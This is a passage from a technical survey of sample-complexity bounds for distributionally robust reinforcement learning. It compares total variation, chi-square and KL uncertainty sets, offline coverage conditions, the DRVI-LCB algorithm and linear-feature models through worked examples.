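| Uncertainty set | Rate per pair | Direct threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁶ | 18,000 |
| Total variation, σ = 0.5 | 2 × 10⁴ | 1,600 |
| Chi-square, σ = 1 | 10⁸ | 4 million |

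Measuring the shift by chi-square takes thousands of times as much data as measuring it by total variation. The constants matter a lot, but the order is the same in both columns.

One might suspect that the chi-square radius is simply more demanding. In fact the total variation set is the larger of the two. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

TV(P, P⁰) ≤ ½ √( χ²(P‖P⁰) ),

so every kernel within chi-square radius 1 is also within total variation radius 0.5. A policy can therefore protect against *more* environments and still take less data to learn. Its guaranteed value will be lower, but the learner doesn't have to know the nominal kernel as precisely to find it.

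The difference arises because the adversary can break a running machine in the total variation problem but not in the chi-square problem. In the chi-square problem, the two repair methods succeed 50% and 50.02% of the time. This changes the robust value by about 2 because a repaired machine runs forever. In the total variation problem, a repaired machine lasts about two steps, so the success rates have to be 50% and 51% to produce the same gap in robust value.

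This makes the result for total variation depend on a detail of the definition. Shi and colleagues allow the worst kernel to use transitions that are impossible under the nominal one. Yang, Zhang and Zhang rule them out, even for sets that they define by the L₁ distance, which is twice the total variation distance. Under their rule a running machine is safe again. With σ = 0.5, the worst-case success probability is still p − 0.5, and the repair problem has almost exactly the same numbers as the chi-square one, with a threshold of 4 million. For σ between 1−γ and ½, the two-point method gives a lower bound of order

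SA·σ / ( (1−γ)⁴ε² )

for such a set, which is *above* the standard rate by a factor of σ/(1−γ).

Robust learning needs less data under total variation because the adversary can send the system to the worst state from anywhere, not because of total variation itself. A designer who uses total variation but excludes impossible transitions, such as a robot jumping through a wall, gets a less pessimistic policy but no longer gets the reduction in data.

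### Logs that contain every action

Shi and colleagues extend both pairs of bounds from a simulator to a log of N independent transitions. They assume uniform coverage, meaning that every state-action pair has a probability of at least μ_min > 0 at each draw. The factor SA in the simulator bounds then becomes 1/μ_min. For total variation, the lower bound is of order

1 / ( μ_min(1−γ)² max{1−γ, σ} ε² )

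transitions, and the upper bound matches it up to logarithms. For chi-square, the three regimes of Theorem 4 carry over with the same substitution, and so does the closer estimate above.

The substitution works because the hard problems differ only in the outcomes of the two repair methods. If each method accounts for a share μ_min of the log, the log contains about Nμ_min outcomes of each, and this number replaces the number of simulator samples per pair. When the log covers all pairs equally, μ_min = 1/(SA) and the two bounds coincide; otherwise the log has to be longer. With γ = 0.99, σ = 0.5, ε = 1 and the rarest pair making up one transition in 10,000, the total variation rate is 2 × 10⁸ transitions, ignoring constants.

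These lower bounds apply to logged data, but they measure coverage crudely. They use μ_min, which depends on the rarest state-action pair even if the optimal robust policy never takes that action, whereas the coefficient C_rob excludes such actions. If the hospital's doctors never tried some obviously harmful treatment, μ_min is zero and the corollaries don't apply, although the log may be adequate. The corollaries also assume independent transitions, so they don't directly cover logs made of whole trajectories.

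### One budget for all the actions in a state

So far the adversary has had a separate budget at each state-action pair, which is unrealistic in some problems. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a shop that orders stock before it knows the demand. With separate budgets, the adversary can make demand low when the order is large and high when the order is small, as though customers reacted to the order. Li, Wang and Si therefore study s-rectangular sets, in which the divergences across a state's A actions may total at most Aσ.

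Choosing actions at random can help when the adversary has a single budget to divide among them. Suppose two repair methods each succeed with probability 0.9, and the adversary has a chi-square budget of 0.2. If the operator always uses the same method, the adversary uses the whole budget on it and lowers its success probability to 0.9 − √(0.2 × 0.09) = 0.77. If the operator chooses by tossing a fair coin, the adversary's best response is to split the budget evenly, which lowers the success probability only to 0.9 − √(0.1 × 0.09) = 0.81. When each action has a separate budget, some deterministic policy is always optimal, so a learner has far fewer policies to consider.

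Li, Wang and Si prove an upper bound of SA/(P_min(1−γ)⁴ε²) samples for KL with a simulator, which grows only linearly in SA despite the larger class of policies. They prove the same bound for a family of divergences that includes chi-square. The earlier upper bounds of Yang, Zhang and Zhang grew like S²A² for KL and S²A³ for chi-square. The abstract of Li, Wang and Si's AISTATS 2026 version leaves out 1/P_min, but both theorems contain it. With separate budgets, by contrast, the chi-square upper bound has a factor of 1+σ and does not depend on P_min.

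Li, Wang and Si do not prove a lower bound. The only such bound they list for s-rectangular sets is the chi-square bound of Yang, Zhang and Zhang. It applies directly to shared budgets because it uses one action per state, which leaves no other action to share the budget with, but it also has the weaknesses described above. The example with swapped repair methods is harder to extend to shared budgets. The adversary could move budget from one method to the other, and the operator could respond by mixing them, so the value lost by a wrong choice would have to be recalculated.

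They also ran simulations on Yang, Zhang and Zhang's hard problem, with γ = 0.9 and σ = 0.1. With a fixed number of samples per state-action pair, the error divided by log(SA) did not increase as the number of states grew from 10 to 1,000. This supports the linear growth in SA on that problem but can't show whether the factors 1/P_min and 1/(1−γ)⁴ are necessary.

For sets defined by general norms, such as L_p distances, the main result comes from Clavier and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with General L_p Norms*. Wang and colleagues describe its rate as minimax optimal, which means that a lower bound matches the upper one, and give it as

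SA / ( (1−γ)²ε² ) × min{ 1/(1−γ), 1/σ },

the same as for total variation. Li, Wang and Si add that the analysis also gives near-optimal rates for norm-based sets with a shared budget, but that it does not directly extend to sets defined by a divergence such as KL or chi-square.

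## How close do offline algorithms come to the bounds, and what must the logs cover?

Shi and Chi pair their lower bounds for KL sets with DRVI-LCB (distributionally robust value iteration with lower confidence bounds), an algorithm for the same kind of log. They prove that it works even if the log covers only some state-action pairs. By their comparison, earlier guarantees for KL sets required the log to include every state-action pair, and some required a number of samples that grew exponentially with the effective horizon.

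### Value iteration with a penalty

DRVI-LCB first estimates the nominal kernel from the observed frequencies at each state-action pair and step. It then solves the robust Bellman equation backwards from the last step. At each pair it finds the worst case by searching over the single dual variable λ, subtracts a penalty b, and rounds any negative result up to zero. The learned policy takes the action with the highest resulting value. The penalty is

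b = min{ c · (H/σ) · √( L / (P̂_min·N) ), H },

where N is the number of times the log shows the pair at that step, P̂_min is the smallest positive transition probability estimated there, L is log(KHS/δ) for a failure probability δ, and c is a constant. A pair missing from the log gets the full penalty H.

This form comes from the dual, in which the worst-case value is the maximum over λ of −λ log E[exp(−V/λ)] − λσ. The first term never exceeds H and the maximum is never negative, so the best λ is at most H/σ. Sampling error changes an estimated probability p by a relative amount of about 1/√(pN), so the expectation inside the logarithm has a relative error of at most about 1/√(P_min·N). Taking the logarithm turns this into an absolute error of the same size, and multiplying by λ scales it by at most H/σ.

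Without a penalty, a short log can badly mislead a learner that uses a KL set. Suppose the log shows the machine at full speed only twice at some step, and it survived both times. If the true breakage probability is 0.1, the machine survives both times in 81% of such logs. The estimated breakage probability is then zero, and no radius can raise it, so the learner treats full speed as perfectly safe in every allowed environment. DRVI-LCB applies the full penalty to such a rare state-action pair, so it favors an action that appears more often in the log.

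When the penalties exceed the estimation errors everywhere, the learner never overestimates the robust value of its own policy. Its shortfall then depends only on how far it underestimates π⋆. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes this as the general advantage of optimising a lower confidence bound, since the log has to cover only one good policy instead of all of them. In the robust problem that policy is π⋆, and C_rob measures how well the log covers it.

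The guarantee follows by adding up the penalties. A pair appears about K·d_b times at a given step, and by the definition of C_rob the average of 1/√N over the visits of π⋆ is at most about 2√(S·C_rob/K). Over H steps, the shortfall is therefore at most of order

(H²/σ) · √( S·C_rob / (P_min·K) ).

Setting this equal to ε and counting H transitions per trajectory gives the first term of Shi and Chi's sample size,

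S·C_rob·H⁵ / (P_min σ²ε²) + H / (d_min·P_log),

up to constants and logarithms. In the second term, d_min is the smallest positive probability with which the log shows any pair at any step, and P_log is the smallest positive transition probability at any logged pair. With discounting, the two terms become S·C_rob/(P_min(1−γ)⁴σ²ε²) and 1/(d_min·P_log).

The second term, the burn-in cost, does not depend on ε. With that many transitions, the log very probably contains every outcome that a logged action can have. With fewer, P̂_min may not account for a rare outcome, and the penalty may be too small. Extra records can therefore weaken the guarantee. If the operator tries a reckless action once in a million episodes, the burn-in rises to at least a million trajectories, even if π⋆ never takes that action. If the operator had never tried it, the action would have received the full penalty without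 adding to the burn-in.

The method of Wang and Zou shrinks the uncertainty set as the log grows, and its guarantee applies only to the environment that produced the log. This guarantee therefore can't be compared with the robust lower bounds.

### Two gaps, both in the horizon and one in the radius

The table compares the first term of the guarantee with Shi and Chi's lower bounds for finite horizons, leaving out constants and logarithms.

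| Radius σ | Guarantee for DRVI-LCB | Lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(20H) | S·C_rob·H⁵/(P_min σ²ε²) | S·C_rob·H⁴/ε² | H/(P_min σ²) |
| log(1/P_min) − 6 to log(1/P_min) − 5 | S·C_rob·H⁵/(P_min σ²ε²) | S·C_rob·H³/(P_min σ²ε²) | H² |

Shi and Chi describe DRVI-LCB as near-optimal at the large radii, where its upper bound exceeds the lower bound only by a factor of H², where H is the horizon. But their theorem requires H to be at least about 5,962, so that factor is at least 35 million. At σ = 1/(20H), the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is 400H³/P_min. The theorem also requires P_min to be at most 1/H, so this ratio is at least 5 × 10¹⁷, and it grows without limit as σ goes to zero.

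The growth at small radii comes from the penalty, not from the learning problem. For the machine with H = 10 and 100,000 logged visits to full speed at the first step, the standard error of the breakage rate is about 0.001. An error of that size changes the robust value by about 0.005 at σ = 0.1 and about 0.006 at σ = 0.01. With c and L set to 1, the penalty rises from 1 to 10 between the same two radii, which is enough to cancel the whole value. The real error hardly changes because the best λ is large when σ is small, and −λ log E[exp(−V/λ)] is then close to an ordinary average, whose error does not grow with λ.

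An ordinary, non-robust learner is enough when the KL radius σ is at most 2ε²/H⁴. By Pinsker's inequality, a kernel within that radius differs from the nominal one by at most √(σ/2) in total variation at each step, which lowers the value of any policy by at most (H²/2)√(σ/2). This loss is ε/2 when σ = 2ε²/H⁴, so a pessimistic non-robust learner that comes within ε/2 of π⋆ in the nominal environment is ε-optimal in the robust problem. If the usual rate for such learners also holds when π⋆ is the policy to match, the data requirement is of order S·C_rob·H⁴/ε², the same as the lower bound. At radii just above 2ε²/H⁴, DRVI-LCB's guarantee is of order S·C_rob·H¹³/(P_min ε⁶), so most of the gap between the upper and lower bounds at small radii remains.

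With a simulator, the KL upper bound of Wang and colleagues also returns to the standard rate as σ goes to zero. Their algorithm works with a log that covers every state-action pair evenly too, so the factor 1/σ² is avoidable there.

At large radii, the gap is more likely due to a loose lower bound than to a loose guarantee for the algorithm. With a simulator, the repair problem gives a lower bound of SA·σe^σ/((1−γ)⁴ε²), and e^σ is close to 1/P_min when σ is just below log(1/P_min). The same calculation works for a log that covers all state-action pairs evenly, because the KL divergence depends only on the expected number of visits to each pair. In the discounted setting, the resulting bound has the same fourth power of the effective horizon as the guarantee for DRVI-LCB. The two differ by a power of σ, which is logarithmic in 1/P_min.

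A result from online learning supports this. *ORVIT* (2025) proves a lower bound of order H⁵SA/(P_min ε²) for KL sets when the learner can choose its actions while collecting data from the nominal environment. An online learner could follow a fixed behaviour policy and then run an offline algorithm on the log, so offline learning from such a log needs at least as much data. The bound can't hold at radii so small that an ordinary learner suffices, but where it does hold, it has the same H⁵ factor as DRVI-LCB.

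The burn-in requirement is also partly unavoidable. In the worst-path pair of problems, one action is safe and the other breaks the machine with probability α. Suppose the log has N independent transitions, each of which uses each action with probability d. The earlier argument then applies with dα in place of P_min, so at any radius above log(1/α), a log with N ≤ 1/(4dα) is too short. This threshold has the same form as 1/(d_min·P_log), so the burn-in term reflects the difficulty that the offline P_min does not.

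*Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk* (2026) proves a newer lower bound for an offline problem closely related to the KL one. It fixes λ in advance and applies the entropic risk, −λ log E[exp(−V/λ)], at every step. This is the worst-case value when an adversary can change the distribution by any amount but is penalized λ per unit of KL divergence. The lower bound grows exponentially with the effective horizon, plausibly because the adversary can multiply the odds of a bad outcome by up to exp(V/λ), and V can be as large as 1/(1−γ). When the KL divergence instead has a fixed limit σ, the best λ adjusts to the size of V, which prevents this exponential growth. The paper's algorithm matches the lower bound in its dependence on S, clipped coverage and ε, and has the same exponential form, but there is still a gap that grows with the effective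 horizon. As the aversion to risk goes to zero, the lower bound becomes S·C/((1−γ)³ε²), where C is the clipped coverage coefficient, which is the ordinary offline rate without robustness.

### A test on a gambling game

Shi and Chi tested DRVI-LCB on the gambler's problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A gambler bets on coin flips, winning the stake on heads and losing it on tails. The game ends when the balance reaches 0 or 50, or after H = 100 bets. The reward is 1 for reaching 50 and 0 otherwise. The states are the 51 possible balances, and the actions are the possible stakes. In the nominal environment, the coin lands heads with probability 0.6.

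In the main test, the learner gets N independent samples for every balance, stake and step. The game has 676 combinations of balance and stake and runs for 100 steps, so N = 100 gives 6.8 million transitions and N = 5,000 gives 338 million. Shi and Chi compared DRVI-LCB with the same robust value iteration without a penalty, at σ = 0.1, and repeated each experiment 10 times. At N = 100, DRVI-LCB had a smaller shortfall from every starting balance. Both methods improved as N rose from 100 to 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000, and DRVI-LCB needed fewer samples to reach a given shortfall. DRVI-LCB also did better when the learner instead had whole trajectories from a gambler who bet at random, and its advantage was largest when there were few trajectories.

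Policies learned from N = 1,000 samples at σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.2 also played 3,000 games at each of several heads probabilities between 0.25 and 0.75, and were compared with the best non-robust policy for the nominal coin. The non-robust policy did best near 0.6, but it won much less often than the robust ones once the heads probability fell below about 0.5. The radii explain this, because each robust policy is optimised for the worst coin its radius allows. That coin lands heads about 53% of the time at σ = 0.01, so the game is still favourable, but only about 29% of the time at σ = 0.2. Small bets suit a favourable coin because luck averages out over many of them, while an unfavourable coin calls for a few large bets before the losses add up.

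This experiment tests the algorithm, not the lower bound. One game can't show what every algorithm would need on the hardest problem in a class, and this game also doesn't meet the lower bound's conditions. Its horizon H is 100, far below the required 5,962, and its rarest transition under a real bet has probability 0.4, while the theorem requires at most 1/H.

The upper bound is also too loose to explain the results. At N = 5,000, with constants and logarithms set to 1, it allows a shortfall of about 2,200 in a game where the maximum payoff is 1. The corresponding penalty is about 22 at each step, which would reduce every estimated value before a win to zero. A penalty that helps in this game must therefore be much smaller than the formula gives with c = 1. The experiment supports the idea of penalising poorly known actions, but it does not test whether the required sample size grows like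 H⁵ or 1/σ².

### States that the log never shows

More data does not help if the logs omit the decisive state. In the earlier example with a one-in-a-million breakage risk, the two problems differ only in which action is safer when the machine is running at step 1. Suppose every logged trajectory starts with the machine already broken. The logs from the two problems then have the same distribution for any number of trajectories. Every test therefore errs at least half the time on one of the problems, and every learner has at least a 1/2 chance of falling short by 21.5 or more on one of them. C_rob is infinite here, so DRVI-LCB correctly has no performance guarantee.

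Ordinary offline learning has the same limitation. How robustness changes the coverage requirement depends on which states the adversary can reach. A KL set allows only transitions that are possible under the nominal kernel, so π⋆ can't reach any new state in a shifted environment. For a given policy, a KL set therefore changes how often a state must appear in the log, but not which states must appear.

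The change in frequency can still be large, so even a log produced by the optimal policy π⋆ can give poor coverage of the environments that a robust policy must withstand. For example, if π⋆ produced the log in a problem with ten states and visits one of them with probability 0.001, the clipped coefficient without robustness would be at most 1. At σ = 0.1, the adversary can raise the probability of that visit to about 0.037, so C_rob is at least 37. If reaching the state takes two such rare transitions in a row, C_rob is at least about 1,400.

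A total variation set that permits transitions impossible in the nominal environment requires the logs to cover more. Suppose a running machine earns 1 per step and never jams in the nominal environment. If it did jam, it would earn nothing until the operator restarted it, and only one of two levers would do that. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and two versions of the problem differ only in which lever works.

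| Set, σ = 0.1 | Right lever | Fair coin between levers | Wrong lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total variation | 9.10 | 8.49 | 5.26 |

The table gives robust values from the running state. Under KL the levers don't matter, because no allowed kernel jams the machine. Under total variation the worst kernel jams it with probability 0.1 at each step, but a log that starts with a running machine never contains a jam, whatever the behaviour policy. The two problems again produce identical logs, so every learner has at least a 1/2 chance of losing about 0.61 or more on one of them. With very many levers, only one of which works, the unavoidable loss approaches 3.8, or 81 at γ = 0.99.

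With a total variation set of this kind, the adversary can send the system from any state to any other. For C_rob to be finite, the log must therefore include π⋆'s action in every state at every step after the first. This makes C_rob at least 1 when σ is at least 1/S, whereas under KL it can be as low as 1/S. One way to meet the requirement is to start some logged episodes in states the nominal environment never reaches, for example by jamming the machine on purpose. Another is to assume that the worst state is a permanent failure that earns nothing, so decisions there don't matter.

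In *Minimax Optimal and Computationally Efficient Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Xu (2024) conjecture that a policy learned only from nominal data could be arbitrarily bad if a shift creates new states. The levers are a simple example. Liu and Xu's theorems assume a log that covers everything the shifted environments can contain.

### Too many states to count

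The bounds so far grow with the number of states, which is hopeless for a robot with a camera or a hospital with detailed patient records. Liu and Xu instead describe each state-action pair by d known features, which are non-negative weights φ₁(s, a), …, φ_d(s, a) that add up to 1. The nominal transition probabilities are mixtures

P⁰(s′ | s, a) = φ₁(s, a)μ₁(s′) + … + φ_d(s, a)μ_d(s′),

so the learner has to estimate only d unknown distributions μ_i per step. The adversary can move each μ_i by up to σ in total variation, and every pair that uses that feature feels the change. Wang, Shi and Chi (2024), in *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes*, study the same model.

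Both groups replace the frequency counts with regressions on the features and subtract a penalty that is large when the log has little data on the features in use. The table omits constants and logarithms, and its last two rows are for logs that cover all d features about as evenly as possible.

| Algorithm | What the log must cover | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier method of Blanchet and colleagues | features that π⋆ uses in any allowed environment | C₁·d⁴H⁴/ε² |
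| DROP (Wang, Shi and Chi) | the same, with clipping | C_rob·d²H⁴/ε² |
| DRPVI (Liu and Xu) | all features | d²H⁴/ε² |
| VA-DRPVI (Liu and Xu) | all features | d²H²·min{1/σ, H}²/ε² |

C₁ and C_rob are versions of the coverage coefficient for features. Since C_rob is at most d·C₁, DROP needs fewer trajectories than the earlier method by a factor of at least d. VA-DRPVI gives less weight to transitions whose next value varies a lot. It benefits from a larger radius σ because the robust values of any two states differ by at most about 1/σ, as in the simulator results for total variation.

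Liu and Xu also prove a lower bound. Their hard problems have a good state and a bad state, and in the nominal environment the system stays in the state where it starts. An action in the good state is a list of d yes-or-no choices. Each choice has a separate unknown right answer at each of the H steps, so there are 2^{dH} possible problems. Each right answer slightly raises the average reward, which the learner observes with random noise. The average reward in the bad state is zero. The behaviour policy selects yes for at most one choice at a time, so each trajectory gives little information about any one of them.

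The proof uses Assouad's method, which treats the dH choices as separate two-point problems and adds up the losses. Liu and Xu set the reward differences so small that, for any single choice, the KL divergence between the two logs stays below 1/4 over all K trajectories. Every learner then gets a constant fraction of the choices wrong on average in some problem, and its shortfall is at least

d^{3/2}·H / (128√K).

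Equivalently, it needs at least d³H²/(16,384ε²) trajectories. On these problems, VA-DRPVI's guarantee on the shortfall is larger than the lower bound by a factor of order √d, which corresponds to a factor of order d in the number of trajectories.

*On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) goes beyond comparing two problems in another way. Its lower bound, for ordinary offline learning, compares the average data distributions of families of problems. These averages can be hard to tell apart even when individual members of the families are not, so the technique might also help to hide a decisive state among many in the robust setting.

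Liu and Xu suspect that the robust problem with features is harder than the ordinary one, for two reasons. First, their bounds contain a maximum over all kernels in the uncertainty set, so good coverage in the nominal environment may not be enough. Second, their bounds add up the uncertainty of each feature, because a robust learner has to find a separate worst case for each one. An ordinary learner can predict the next value with one regression, in which errors in different features may cancel.

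Their hard problems do not establish either point. The problems differ only in their rewards, so no transitions need to be estimated. The adversary can move the system from the good state to the bad one, which the log covers better, so the nominal kernel has the worst coverage. Adding up the features separately changes the bound by at most a constant factor in the hardest of these problems. For radii up to 3/4, the theorem shows that robustness doesn't make this family much easier, but the ordinary problem with σ = 0 gives a bound of the same order.

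Even that conclusion depends on the construction allowing a shift only at the first step. With that restriction, at σ = 0.5 and H = 100, the system spends about 50 steps in the good state on average in the worst case. If the adversary could act at every step, as the general model allows, the system would spend only about two steps there, and the same argument would give a bound about 25 times smaller.
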